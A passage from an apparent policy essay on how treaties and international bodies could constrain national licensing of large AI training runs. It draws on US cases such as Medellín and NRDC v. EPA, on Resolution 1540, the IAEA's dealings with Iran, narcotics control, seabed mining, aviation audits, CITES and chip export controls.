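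To avoid this, British governments usually get the legislation through Parliament before ratifying a treaty. Parliament passed the Chemical Weapons Act in April 1996, and Britain ratified the Convention the following month. The Act made it an offence to produce or use the most dangerous chemicals without a licence from a minister. The Netherlands passed an implementing act too, because the Convention requires states to prohibit and punish certain conduct but does not set the penalties. For a treaty that needs licences, inspectors and criminal penalties, the two systems differ less in practice than in theory. The clearest exception is the European Union, whose members' courts apply many of its rules directly and give them priority over national statutes.

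### The United States and the *Avena* judgment

The US Constitution lists treaties alongside federal statutes as the "supreme Law of the Land", but since 1829 the Supreme Court has distinguished between self-executing treaties, which courts apply without a further statute, and treaties that Congress must first implement. Whether a treaty is self-executing can depend on a few words. In the 1829 case, the Court read an 1819 treaty with Spain as promising that the United States would confirm certain land grants in future, so the grants needed legislation. Four years later it examined the Spanish text, under which the treaty itself confirmed the grants, and held the same clause to be self-executing.

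The leading modern case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). José Ernesto Medellín, a Mexican national, had been sentenced to death in Texas for murder. The police had not told him he could ask his consulate for help, although the Vienna Convention on Consular Relations required them to. Mexico took his case and others to the International Court of Justice, which held in *Avena* (2004) that the United States must review the convictions and sentences of 51 Mexicans. President George W. Bush then issued a memorandum telling state courts to give effect to the judgment. The Texas courts refused because state law limited repeated challenges to a conviction, and the Supreme Court upheld their decision six to three.

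Nobody disputed that *Avena* bound the United States under international law. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for five justices, found no text that also made it domestic law. A protocol to the consular convention let the international court hear the dispute but did not mention the effect of its judgments. Under Article 94 of the UN Charter, each member "undertakes to comply" with judgments against it, which Roberts read as a promise of future action by the government and Congress. The same article lets the winning state go to the Security Council if the losing state refuses to comply, and the United States has a veto there. Roberts wrote that there would be "nothing to veto" if American courts had to apply the judgments automatically.

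The President's memorandum failed for a related reason. Only Congress can turn a treaty that is not self-executing into domestic law, so the President could not do it by writing to state courts. He could still comply by any other constitutional means.

Justice Stephen Breyer argued in dissent that the Court was looking for words that negotiators seldom write. Countries give effect to treaties in different ways, and in Britain treaties nearly always need legislation, so negotiators writing for dozens of countries have little reason to specify how a treaty takes effect in one of them. Breyer preferred to weigh several factors, and warned that the ruling cast doubt on some 70 other treaties with similar clauses. Roberts replied that under Breyer's approach senators could not know what they were voting for. Breyer was probably right about how negotiators write treaties, but anyone drafting an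 AI treaty now knows the majority's test and can word the treaty to meet it.

Most of the proposals for an AI body would fail that test as they stand. In the draft treaty in *If Anyone Builds It*, for instance, states promise to ban large training runs, in wording that resembles the UN Charter's "undertakes to comply". If the United States ratified such a text without passing an implementing statute, no American regulator would gain the power to refuse a licence. The President could use export controls, as in the June 2026 directive to Anthropic, but they offer no obvious way to stop a company from training a model in the United States or releasing it to Americans.

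The Supreme Court left two ways to give an international tribunal's judgments domestic force. A treaty can do so if its terms show that intention and the arrangement is constitutional. Congress can also give such judgments general effect by statute. Congress could undo either with a later statute, which would override an earlier treaty in American courts but leave the international duty in place.

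### Methyl bromide and the limits of a treaty body's decisions

*Medellín* concerned a court's judgment, but an international AI body would more often make technical decisions about thresholds, tests and exemptions. A closer case is *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), from the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears many challenges to regulators.

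The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, requires states to phase out certain chemicals. In 1997 its parties agreed that developed countries would stop producing and consuming methyl bromide, a pesticide, by 2005, except for uses the parties agreed were critical. Congress let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) permit critical uses "to the extent consistent with the Montreal Protocol".

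The United States asked for about 10,000 tonnes for 2005. At a special meeting in March 2004, the parties allowed 8,942 tonnes, of which 7,659 could be newly produced and the rest had to come from existing stocks. They also said each country should take its available stocks into account and apply criteria they had agreed earlier. Under those criteria, a country could allow new production only if stocks were insufficient and users had taken every feasible step to reduce their need.

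The EPA authorised the full amount of new production and let non-critical users draw on the stocks, which appeared to be at least as large as the whole American allocation. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued, arguing that the agency had ignored the parties' conditions.

The group first had to show that the rule harmed its members. The court had dismissed the case on this point, but reversed itself after new evidence put a person's lifetime risk of non-fatal skin cancer from the rule at between 1 in 129,000 and 1 in 200,000. At that rate, two to four of the group's nearly half a million members could expect to get it. Opponents of an AI licence would struggle to produce such figures, because nobody has a comparable model of the harm from one training run. A US statute that made an international decision binding might therefore have little effect in court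 unless it also said who could sue.

The group lost on the main issue. Judge Raymond Randolph held that the parties' decisions were not "law" under the Clean Air Act and that federal courts could not enforce them. The Protocol did not say that the decisions would bind domestic courts, and it contained no conditions for critical uses. The parties had only agreed to agree on those conditions later. Randolph compared the case to a treaty on saving fuel whose members later met and settled on a speed limit of 45 miles an hour. He thought nobody would say that their decision had changed American traffic law.

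Randolph also had a constitutional concern that, if the decisions were law, Congress had either handed lawmaking power to an international body or allowed others to amend a treaty without the President's signature and the Senate's consent. He avoided ruling on this by reading the statute as creating an "ongoing international political commitment". Judge Harry Edwards agreed with the result but stressed that it was narrow and, in his view, left open whether an international tribunal's judgment might bind the United States at home.

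The statute also defined the Montreal Protocol to include "adjustments" that the parties adopted later, which are formal changes to the schedule that need no new ratification. Both sides agreed that the methyl bromide decisions were not adjustments. For methyl bromide, Congress required the EPA to follow the phase-out schedule in force on 21 October 1998 and forbade a stricter one. Congress can therefore adopt an international schedule, including later changes to it, or adopt only the version in force on a particular date.

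Under the ruling, an AI treaty might still bind an American regulator if it were built as a ban with exemptions. The Protocol's text, which Congress had adopted, prohibited methyl bromide except to the extent that the parties permitted it. The EPA had kept within the permitted tonnage, so the case concerned only the conditions attached to it. An agency that issued permits when the parties had approved nothing would arguably breach the ban itself. By the same reasoning, an international body might have more influence over American licences if its approval lifted a statutory ban than if it could only object to otherwise lawful runs. After Randolph's opinion, though, a court might refuse to enforce even such a ban unless Congress worded it more clearly.

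### The argument over delegation

A case note in the *American Journal of International Law*, *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency. 464 F.3d 1* (2017), classes Randolph's constitutional remarks as dicta, meaning that they were unnecessary to the decision and do not bind later courts. *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), an Opinio Juris blog post from the week after the ruling, asked whether the decisions of international organisations are only political commitments. There is good reason to doubt that they are, because a country that produced twice the methyl bromide the parties had allowed would breach the Protocol. The parties' decision on quantities therefore has legal effect between states, and Randolph did not need to deny this to hold that American courts could not enforce the decision.

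Randolph cited two law professors on the wider constitutional debate. Julian Ku had argued in 2000 that delegation to international organisations weakens the accountability the Constitution relies on, and that courts should hesitate to give those organisations' acts direct effect in domestic law. Curtis Bradley later defended a similar presumption, which would let the United States join international bodies while Congress kept control of what became law at home.

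Edward Swaine, the other professor, replied in 2004 that the Constitution divides power to keep it from concentrating in one place, and that giving some of it to an international body can serve the same purpose. Andrew Guzman and Jennifer Landsidle argued in 2008 that critics had exaggerated the problem, because states rarely give international bodies real power to make binding rules and usually keep ways to refuse. That is a fair description of most existing organisations, but it is less reassuring about an AI body designed to have the powers that states have usually withheld.

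### Could Congress require international approval?

If Congress prohibited the Commerce Department from licensing any training run above 10²⁶ operations unless an international AI body had approved it, a court could not avoid the constitutional issue by reading the statute narrowly, as Randolph did.

The objection that Congress cannot delegate its lawmaking power has seldom succeeded. The Supreme Court struck down federal statutes on this ground only in the mid-1930s, and in June 2025 it rejected a challenge to a fund that subsidises telephone and internet services. Congress must supply an "intelligible principle" to guide whoever uses the power. A clause requiring the AI body to approve a run only if tests showed no serious risk of mass casualties would therefore be safer from this objection than one that let it refuse for any reason. In the 2025 case, however, a private company only advised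 a federal agency, which made the final decision, whereas here the outside body could prevent the agency from acting.

Supporters could point out that Congress often makes its laws depend on other people's decisions. In 1939 the Supreme Court upheld a scheme under which tobacco inspection rules applied to a market only if two-thirds of the growers voting agreed. The Lacey Act bans trade in wildlife taken in breach of foreign law, including laws passed after the Act itself, and appeal courts have accepted this. Congress could also ban the largest training runs altogether, and on this view the international body would decide only whether a condition for lifting that ban had been met.

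The closest precedent comes from trade. A statute implementing agreements with Canada and later Mexico requires the Commerce Department to act consistently with the decisions of binational panels on certain import duties, and some panel members are foreigners. In 1997 the D.C. Circuit dismissed a constitutional challenge because the group that brought it lacked standing, so the arrangement has survived without a ruling on whether it is constitutional. Congress had also authorised the President to accept the panels' decisions himself if a court struck down the requirement that the department follow them.

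Opponents would also rely on the Appointments Clause, which sets out how the government must choose officials who exercise significant authority under American law. Members of an international council would not be appointed that way. A developer could also argue that it had no fair chance to contest a refusal, because the ordinary statute on judicial review covers federal agencies and not international bodies. An American court might be able to check only whether the council had given its approval.

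Congress could reduce these risks by making the international decision a strong presumption. If the international body objected, the Department would have to refuse a licence unless the President found in writing that national security required the run. An American official would then make the final decision, and the developer could challenge that decision in an American court. This version would probably survive a legal challenge. A clause with no presidential exception is defensible but much less certain to survive. The exception would, however, allow the President to license a model the body had rejected.

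### The President's power to refuse an inspection

Congress kept this kind of exception when it implemented the Chemical Weapons Convention. Article IX of the convention lets any party request a challenge inspection of any site in another party's territory, and that party "shall permit" it. Inspectors may arrive 12 hours after the state receives notice. The host state may shield sensitive installations and unrelated secrets, but it has no right to refuse the inspection. Only the convention's Executive Council can stop it, by a three-quarters vote that excludes the requesting and inspected states.

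The U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse* still lets the President deny a request to inspect any facility if he determines that the inspection may threaten national security. If the owner does not consent to a challenge inspection, the government must also obtain a criminal search warrant from a judge, based on probable cause. Under the U.S. Code's *Authority to conduct inspections*, every inspection needs authorisation from the US National Authority, the office that deals with the Convention's inspectors.

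Smithson, writing in Issues in Science and Technology while the bill was pending, argued that the power of refusal directly contradicted the treaty and that other states would copy it to keep out inspectors whom Washington wanted to send. Members of Congress who supported the power feared that inspectors would learn military or commercial secrets, although the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the chemical industry had all accepted the treaty's own safeguards. No state appears ever to have requested a challenge inspection, so no President has had to decide whether to refuse one. If a President refused, the United States would breach the Convention even though its officials were obeying American law. Congress would probably want at least the same exception for inspections of AI data centres, whose owners have valuable secrets and sometimes military customers.

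### China

China's constitution does not set the rank of treaties in domestic law. The State Council, China's central government, concludes treaties, and the National People's Congress or its Standing Committee ratifies the important ones, according to Xinhua's *The Law on Foreign Relations of the People's Republic of China* (2023). Article 31 of that law requires the state to take "due measures" to implement and apply its treaties, but doing so must not undermine sovereignty, national security or public interests.

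Moritz Rudolf of Yale Law School considers Article 31 the law's most concerning provision. In *China's Foreign Relations Law* (2023), he argues that its vague terms create great legal uncertainty, because the authorities can broaden what they count as harm as relations with the United States worsen. An AI treaty would be especially vulnerable to this uncertainty, since almost any decision about a leading model affects national security. Article 31 would not excuse China from its obligations to the other parties, but a Chinese regulator could cite it as a reason not to act.

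Chinese courts apply treaties in some private disputes. The new Civil Code that took effect in 2021 left out earlier provisions on the subject, as Conflict of Laws' *Promulgation of the Interpretation of the Supreme People's Court on Several Issues* explains. The Supreme People's Court (2023) responded with an interpretation that took effect in January 2024. According to China Justice Observer (2024), the interpretation reaffirmed that treaties prevail over domestic law in civil and commercial cases with a foreign element.

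A licensing decision by the Cyberspace Administration is an administrative act and falls outside that rule. In administrative cases about international trade, the Supreme People's Court has told judges since 2002 to apply Chinese law and, where a provision has several reasonable meanings, to prefer one that fits China's treaties. This could help a developer or foreign government slightly, but they could hardly use it to make the Cyberspace Administration withdraw its acceptance of a model. China would more likely carry out an AI treaty through new regulations or instructions to the regulator. That could happen faster than an Act of Congress if the Communist Party supported it, but a Chinese court would be unlikely to force the regulator to comply without the Party's support.

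### The Security Council and Resolution 1540

The Security Council can impose duties on states that never agreed to a particular treaty. Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, it must first find a threat to peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It can then order measures such as trade embargoes or authorise force.

The Council used this power in April 2004, when it unanimously adopted Resolution 1540 to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other non-state actors. The resolution requires every state to pass laws prohibiting such actors from acquiring these weapons, to secure related materials, and to maintain export controls with penalties. The Council's 15 members imposed duties on all UN members that would normally take years of treaty negotiations, and several governments complained that it was acting as a world legislature.

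Resolution 1540 still leaves much to national authorities. It requires "appropriate effective" controls but does not specify which export licences a state must refuse. A committee reviews states' reports but cannot overrule their regulators. "Related materials" include technology on national control lists that could be used to make the weapons, so a government could try to bring model weights under the resolution by listing them. A new resolution modelled on 1540 could go further and require every state to license the training of models above a threshold, or to protect their weights from theft, though each national regulator would still decide on individual models.

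Like other international decisions, a Chapter VII order needs a legal mechanism to give it effect in national law. Britain's United Nations Act 1946 lets the government implement non-military measures by order, subject to review by the courts. In China, the foreign ministry issues a notice, and Article 35 of the Foreign Relations Law requires government departments, organisations and individuals to comply with it. A US statute of 1945 lets the President enforce the Security Council's economic sanctions.

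Congress can nevertheless override the Council inside the United States. In the 1960s the Council ordered an embargo on Southern Rhodesia, whose white minority government had declared independence from Britain. Congress passed a law in 1971 that reopened the American market to Rhodesian chrome, and the Treasury issued a general licence for the imports. Opponents sued and lost. The D.C. Circuit wrote that "Congress can denounce treaties if it sees fit to do so", a passage Edwards later quoted in the methyl bromide case. The licence was valid in American law even though the imports breached the embargo, and Congress did not restore the ban until 1977.

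The Security Council is unlikely to adopt binding orders against a permanent member. A Chapter VII resolution needs nine votes and no permanent member voting against, and a permanent member may vote even when the resolution is aimed at it. Resolution 1540 passed because all five wanted to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists, and its general terms did not threaten their own arsenals. The United States and China might support similar duties to keep dangerous models from criminals, especially if their own laws already met the standard. But each could use its veto to protect its own models or an ally's. Once the Council has imposed a measure with no end date, any permanent member can also veto the resolution needed to lift it, so governments may hesitate to support an AI threshold that could outlast the technology it was written for.

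## How existing agencies influence national licences

International agencies already deal with national permits for nuclear plants, drugs, seabed mining and aviation. Of the agencies compared here, only the seabed agency issues permits itself. The others inspect, object in public, or give foreign governments a reason to close their markets.

| Mechanism | Trigger | Procedure | Effect on a national licence | Point of failure |
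|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection and referral (nuclear material) | Inspectors find a breach or cannot account for material | The agency's board reports the state to the Security Council | None, unless the Council acts and the state obeys | A veto in the Council |
| Reporting (drugs) | A state licenses a forbidden use | A board of experts asks for an explanation and publishes its objection | None | Other governments do not impose an embargo |
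| Direct licensing (seabed minerals) | A company applies for a contract | The agency's council approves or refuses | A member state's permission is not enough to mine | A state outside the treaty issues its own permits |
| Conditional market access (aviation, wildlife) | A regulator falls below the agreed standard | Other states restrict its airlines or refuse its goods | The licence stays valid at home but is worth less abroad | The state at fault has too large a market to shut out |

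### Nuclear inspections and the referral of Iran

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. If its inspectors find a breach, the Director General informs the 35-member Board of Governors. The Board calls on the state to correct the breach and, under Article XII of the agency's statute, reports it to the Security Council and the General Assembly, though the statute sets no deadline for the report. The Board cannot suspend a plant's licence.

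The IAEA Board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*, and reported it to the Security Council 15 months later. Iran had not cooperated fully since 2019 over undeclared nuclear material at several sites, according to News' *IAEA board passes resolution demanding information on Iran's uranium stocks* (2026). Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities the day after the finding, and the United States joined the attacks later in June. Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency under a law its parliament had passed (Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026)).

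On 10 June 2026 the IAEA's Board demanded complete information about Iran's uranium. It received no satisfactory answer, and on 9 September it voted by 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia, China and Niger voted against. According to Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the Council is unlikely to act because Russia and China can veto any action. The Council met in late October, and the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, again asked Iran for access. Before the 2025 strikes, the agency had calculated that Iran held about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade. NDTV's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Chief Urges Iran To Grant Access* reports that the fate of this uranium has been uncertain since the strikes.

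Iran argues that the attacks made normal inspections impossible. Its mission to the agency has called the Board's findings "ultra vires", meaning beyond the Board's legal powers (Tabnak's *Iran lashes out at IAEA BoG resolutions, rejects inspection*). The damage may explain why inspectors cannot enter a bombed building. Iran has also withheld updated records of the uranium, and the damage is a weaker reason for that.

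The Board had reported Iran to the Security Council once before, in 2006, and that time Russia and China let the Council act. The Council ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium and imposed several rounds of sanctions when it refused. Iran had a few hundred centrifuges when the Council first gave the order and about 19,000 when it accepted limits in the 2015 nuclear deal. By then, American and European restrictions on its oil and banks went much further than the UN's.

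Negotiators of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal designed it so that a veto in the UN Security Council could not block the return of sanctions. The Council lifted its sanctions, but any party to the deal could complain of a serious breach, and the sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025 and the sanctions came back the next month, although Russia and China dispute that this was valid. A similar clause in an AI treaty could make penalties hard to block, but the permanent members would have to agree to it beforehand.

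A state can also leave the system. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which is the basis for inspections in Iran, allows withdrawal on three months' notice. Ebrahim Azizi, who chairs the Iranian parliament's national security committee, told the Fars news agency that parliament could pass a withdrawal law quickly. The foreign ministry replied that Iran's leaders had made no such decision.

### Peer review of reactor safety

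The 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety requires each party to have a regulator, a licensing system and a ban on running a nuclear power plant without a licence, but national regulators decide about individual reactors. Every three years, governments report on their own performance and answer one another's questions, and they keep the discussion confidential. If a plant is unsafe and cannot be upgraded, the state should close it as soon as practically possible, but may consider its energy needs and the economic cost when choosing the date.

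The Convention on Nuclear Safety requires states to separate their nuclear regulator from bodies that promote nuclear power. Japan's regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted it, and peer review under the convention did not correct this. Japan created an independent regulator only in 2012, after the Fukushima accident. Switzerland then proposed stricter binding rules on reactor design, but the United States and others opposed them, and in 2015 the parties adopted a non-binding declaration instead.

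The European Union had more success because it could offer membership in return. Lithuania, Slovakia and Bulgaria agreed to close eight Soviet-designed reactors as a condition of joining. For AI, peer review could help a regulator that wants to improve, and governments might accept it because it threatens so little. It would do little to stop a government determined to license a particular model.

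### Objections to legal cannabis

The International Narcotics Control Board consists of 13 experts who serve in a personal capacity. They monitor the 1961 Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, under which states must limit cannabis and other listed drugs to medical and scientific use. If the Board believes that a country is seriously endangering the treaty's aims, it can request an explanation, propose remedies and alert the other parties. As a last resort, it can recommend that those parties stop trading drugs with that country.

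In December 2013 Uruguay's parliament voted to license the production and sale of recreational cannabis. The International Narcotics Control Board declared that this broke the 1961 Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, and its president accused Uruguay of a "pirate attitude". Pharmacies nevertheless began selling cannabis in July 2017. Within weeks American banks warned their Uruguayan partners that US law prevented them from handling the proceeds, and Uruguayan banks told the pharmacies to stop selling cannabis or lose their accounts. Some pharmacies stopped, and others took only cash. The licences were still valid, but the banks' need for access to the dollar had obstructed sales more than the Board's objection had.

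Canada legalised recreational cannabis in October 2018. Its foreign minister, Chrystia Freeland, had already conceded to a Senate committee that this would violate some of the country's treaty obligations. The International Narcotics Control Board objected before and after the law took effect. Canada stayed in the 1961 Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, and its health ministry went on licensing growers.

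No embargo followed in either case. Stopping trade in controlled drugs would have hurt patients who need morphine and other medicines, a serious harm to cause over a dispute about cannabis. The United States, long the main defender of strict drug control, also could not credibly lead an embargo, because several of its own states were licensing cannabis shops. An AI body could face the same difficulty if its only serious penalty would harm hospitals or ordinary users.

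The Board has more influence over export licences for medical drugs. Each government sends it an annual estimate of the drugs its country needs, and the Board makes the estimate itself if a government does not. Other states may not knowingly permit exports to that country beyond the estimated total. If shipments exceed the total, the Board can notify the exporting countries, which must then refuse further exports there that year, except for urgent treatment. This works because exporting countries already license every shipment and know from a single figure when to stop. States could copy the system for AI chips, with an annual limit for each importing country, but exporting countries would have to accept limits that reduced their sales.

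### Mining contracts from the International Seabed Authority

Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, no state owns the minerals on the seabed beyond national jurisdiction. To explore or mine there, a company needs a contract from the International Seabed Authority and a member state to sponsor and supervise it. Sponsorship alone gives the company no right to mine. The Authority's 36-member Council decides whether to approve contracts, with advice from a technical commission.

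Disputes go to the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS). Under Article 39 of Annex VI to the convention, the Chamber's decisions are enforceable in member states "in the same manner as judgments or orders of the highest court". In *Medellín*, Justice John Paul Stevens cited this article as wording that makes international judgments part of national law, according to UNCLOS Debate's *Language in implementing advice and consent resolution limits self executability*. The Supreme Court found no comparable wording in the UN Charter. Countries such as Britain would still need a statute to give the article effect. The United States has never joined the convention, and the resolution that senators drafted for joining would have limited the domestic effect of the Chamber's decisions.

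The Chamber had its first contested case only in June 2026. Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI), a subsidiary of the Canadian firm The Metals Company, has held an exploration contract since 2011, sponsored by the Pacific island state of Nauru. In April 2025 President Trump ordered American agencies to speed up seabed mining, including in international waters. The Metals Company soon announced that an American subsidiary would seek permission to mine (EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026)). The Authority's Council then ordered an inquiry into whether contractors were breaching their obligations. NORI called the inquiry unlawful and asked the Chamber to suspend it.

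On 18 July 2026 the Chamber unanimously ordered provisional measures, which protect the parties' rights until judgment. According to ITLOS's *Seabed Disputes Chamber Delivers Its Order in Case Concerning an Inquiry* (2026), the Authority must follow due process and explain its questions so that NORI can answer them properly. The Chamber let the inquiry continue. Article 189 of the convention bars the Chamber from judging how the Authority uses its discretion, but the Chamber treated fair procedure as a separate matter. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *ITLOS Seabed Disputes Chamber Grants Provisional Measures In Landmark Case* (2026) points out that contractors can now challenge the Authority during an investigation, without waiting for its final decision. An AI developer would want the same right against an international licensing body, which would then need time for hearings as well as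 tests.

The Council extended NORI's contract in a decision dated 20 July, two days after the order (International Seabed Authority, 2026). The order may not have been the reason. The Authority had assured the Chamber that it would keep the extension separate from the inquiry, and it found that NORI met all the criteria for renewal, according to Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026). At the same session the Council again failed to complete the rules it needs before commercial mining can begin.

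### American permits outside the treaty

The American procedure is moving faster. Under a 1980 statute, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration can license US citizens and companies to mine the international seabed. A rule of January 2026 lets them apply for exploration and commercial recovery together. The Metals Company's American subsidiary applied the next day for about 65,000 square kilometres of the Pacific, according to Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026). Its sister companies hold contracts from the International Seabed Authority for parts of this area.

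NOAA has since certified the exploration application, a step before the licence itself. Conservation groups sued on 30 September, saying NOAA had released none of the relevant documents (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026)). On 9 November the company said it expected NOAA's next decision by mid-December (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026)). That decision would also be a certification (Boursorama, *Metals Company prévoit une décision de certification*). A NOAA official promised the first commercial permit within 12 months, according to the pro-industry blogger Amanda Van Dyke in *NOAA Commits to First Deep-Sea Mining Certification Within Two Months*.

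The leases that the Interior Department auctioned in November cover seabed in US waters off American Samoa, where the International Seabed Authority has no jurisdiction, and allow only exploration for now (Mother Jones' *Trump administration sells first deep-sea mining leases for 19 cents an acre* (2026)).

At their July session, the Authority's members reaffirmed its exclusive mandate over the international seabed and discussed asking the Chamber for an advisory opinion (Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026)). Article 39 is little help to them because, although a judgment against NORI would be enforceable in Nauru, the American subsidiary has no contract with the Authority and would work under a permit from the United States, which never joined. Members could do more by acting against the subsidiary's suppliers and customers. The Metals Company has relied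 on a ship from the Swiss company Allseas and planned to process minerals in Japan. Switzerland and Japan both belong to the convention and could prohibit such work, but this would mean a dispute with the United States.

Direct licensing therefore gives the international body the most control over companies in member states, but none over states that stay out. A mining group with subsidiaries in several countries can choose between the two systems. AI developers could try the same, but they would need a non-member state with enough chips and electricity for a large training run. The United States would be the obvious candidate if it refused to join.

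### Aviation audits and Mexico's downgrade

Airlines that fly internationally cannot avoid foreign regulators, because their flights have to land in other countries. Under Article 33 of the 1944 Chicago Convention, states must recognise one another's pilot licences and aircraft certificates if these meet the minimum international standards. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets those standards and audits how well governments enforce them. ICAO cannot ground an airline or cancel a certificate, but its audits help other governments decide whose certificates to trust.

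The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also makes its own assessments of countries whose airlines fly to the United States, using ICAO's standards. It examines each country's aviation regulator, not individual airlines. The FAA puts a country in Category 1 if its regulator meets the standards and in Category 2 if it does not. Airlines from a Category 2 country may keep their existing American flights but cannot add new ones, and American airlines may no longer sell seats on those flights under their own flight numbers.

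The FAA downgraded Mexico to Category 2 on 25 May 2021, after a review that began in October 2020 found several failures to meet the standards. The downgrade hurt every Mexican airline with routes to the United States, however safe its own aircraft were. Delta had to remove its flight numbers from flights operated by its partner Aeroméxico. Mexican airlines could not add services to the United States, although their American competitors could still add services to Mexico.

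Mexico's certificates remained valid throughout, and its aviation agency kept the power to issue them. The agency had to correct its inspection and licensing work to regain Category 1, and the FAA gave it technical help. Mexico's Congress also changed the aviation law in 2023. The FAA restored the higher rating on 14 September 2023, almost 28 months after the downgrade. The airlines had a strong interest in reform and pressed for it, but a new law and competent inspectors take time. Mexico had also been downgraded in 2010 and had recovered its rating in about four months, before losing it again in 2021.

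Trager and colleagues propose certifying countries for AI on this model. It improved Mexico's regulator without an international order, but the Mexican government, like the FAA, wanted Mexico to have an aviation agency that foreigners trusted. A government that regarded a powerful AI model as a military asset might choose to lose trade rather than comply.

### Trade suspensions for endangered species

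Governments can penalise a state more quickly under the Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species (CITES). National authorities issue permits for trade in listed animals and plants. If a state lacks adequate laws or repeatedly ignores its duties, a committee of member states can recommend that the others suspend trade with it in some or all listed species. An exporter in that state may still have a valid national permit, but customs officers abroad will refuse the goods.

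The same happened to Mexico in March 2023, when the convention's secretariat told members to suspend commercial trade with it in all listed species because its plan to stop illegal fishing of the totoaba was inadequate. The nets used for this large fish also drown the vaquita, a nearly extinct porpoise. The suspension threatened legal Mexican exports such as crocodile leather. Mexico submitted a better plan, and the suspension ended in April, after less than three weeks. Mexico had to produce only an acceptable plan, which was easier than stopping the fishing.

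Large countries have received gentler treatment. In 1993 the committee criticised both China and Taiwan over trade in rhinoceros horn and tiger parts and invited members to consider trade bans. The following year the United States banned wildlife imports from Taiwan, a much easier target, but not from China, which it said had made more progress.

### Which treaties have had effects

A few cases cannot show whether treaties with penalties generally work better. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) reviewed existing research to find out. According to Steven Hoffman's account for Democracy Without Borders, over ten years his team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects in numbers. The team then combined the results of the 82 higher-quality studies in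 a statistical meta-analysis to estimate an overall effect.

Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, maritime affairs and security mostly did not. Enforcement mechanisms were the only design choice that seemed able to improve treaties in these fields. In their policy brief *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman wrote only that enforcement "could" make such treaties more effective.

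In the underlying studies, researchers could not assign treaties to countries at random. Governments tend to join treaties they already expect to obey, which can make a treaty look more effective than it is. Such comparisons also favour trade agreements, because exporters profit when governments comply and researchers can easily measure the goods crossing a border. A treaty against nuclear terrorism might succeed without leaving comparable evidence.

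These results give only limited support to trade penalties for AI. Tariff agreements regulate trade itself, while a safety treaty with trade penalties would restrict trade as a punishment, so the success of tariff agreements is weak evidence that an import ban would make a government stop a training run. The finding on enforcement is more relevant but more tentative. It is stronger evidence against a purely advisory AI body than for any particular penalty.

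### Who could put pressure on the United States or China

Foreign regulators have put pressure on an American approval before. After a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, China grounded the model within a day and the European Union followed. The FAA at first considered the aircraft safe, but grounded it on 13 March, citing new satellite data and evidence from the crash site, so foreign pressure was probably not the only reason. When the FAA cleared the aircraft again in November 2020, European and Chinese regulators kept it grounded until they had finished their own reviews, so Boeing still needed their approval to return to markets it depended on.

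Control over chip supplies would give a few governments similar power over AI developers. Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, South Korean companies supply most of the fast memory used with them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines. Together, the Taiwanese, South Korean and Dutch governments could slow the growth of American computing power within months. But all three depend on American protection, and the United States could retaliate by withholding the American parts used in ASML's machines.

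Most of the chip penalty is already in use against China. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips since 2022, and the Netherlands and Japan have limited exports of chipmaking equipment since 2023. These measures have slowed Chinese companies and encouraged them to develop their own suppliers. Nobody offered to lift the measures if China changed how it licenses AI. Offering to relax some controls in return for inspections might achieve more than another restriction, but the United States would have to agree.

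Cloud computing gives third countries limited influence. American companies run the largest services, so the United States can cut off other countries more easily than they can cut it off. Governments that host foreign data centres have some influence. Chinese companies have rented advanced American chips in Malaysia and elsewhere in South-East Asia, and a host government could require them to show international approval before a large training run. The companies could respond by moving the work to China, but they would have fewer or weaker chips there.

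Access to customers is probably the best means of influencing American developers, and the European Union has the largest market among the possible critics. At the end of March 2023, a single Italian regulator restricted ChatGPT over privacy. OpenAI responded by adding clearer privacy notices and an age check, and restored the service four weeks later. This affected only the product sold in Italy. Developers can also withhold products from a market, as Meta did with some of its models in the European Union in 2024. A ban on sales would not prevent training or internal use in the United States, and the US government might respond with tariffs. Chinese developers are harder to influence this way because many of them publish their models' weights, which people can download even where the official app is blocked.

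China and the United States have the most influence over each other. In October 2025 China announced broad controls on exports of rare earths, a group of metals used in electronics, cars and weapons. Weeks later Trump and Xi reached a truce that suspended those controls for a year, along with an American rule that had extended export licence requirements to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. Outside pressure had led the United States to suspend a licensing rule without any international agency taking part. But both governments were defending their own industries, and neither has yet used such pressure to make the other refuse to license a dangerous AI model.

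## What international tribunals order about permits, and who carries it out

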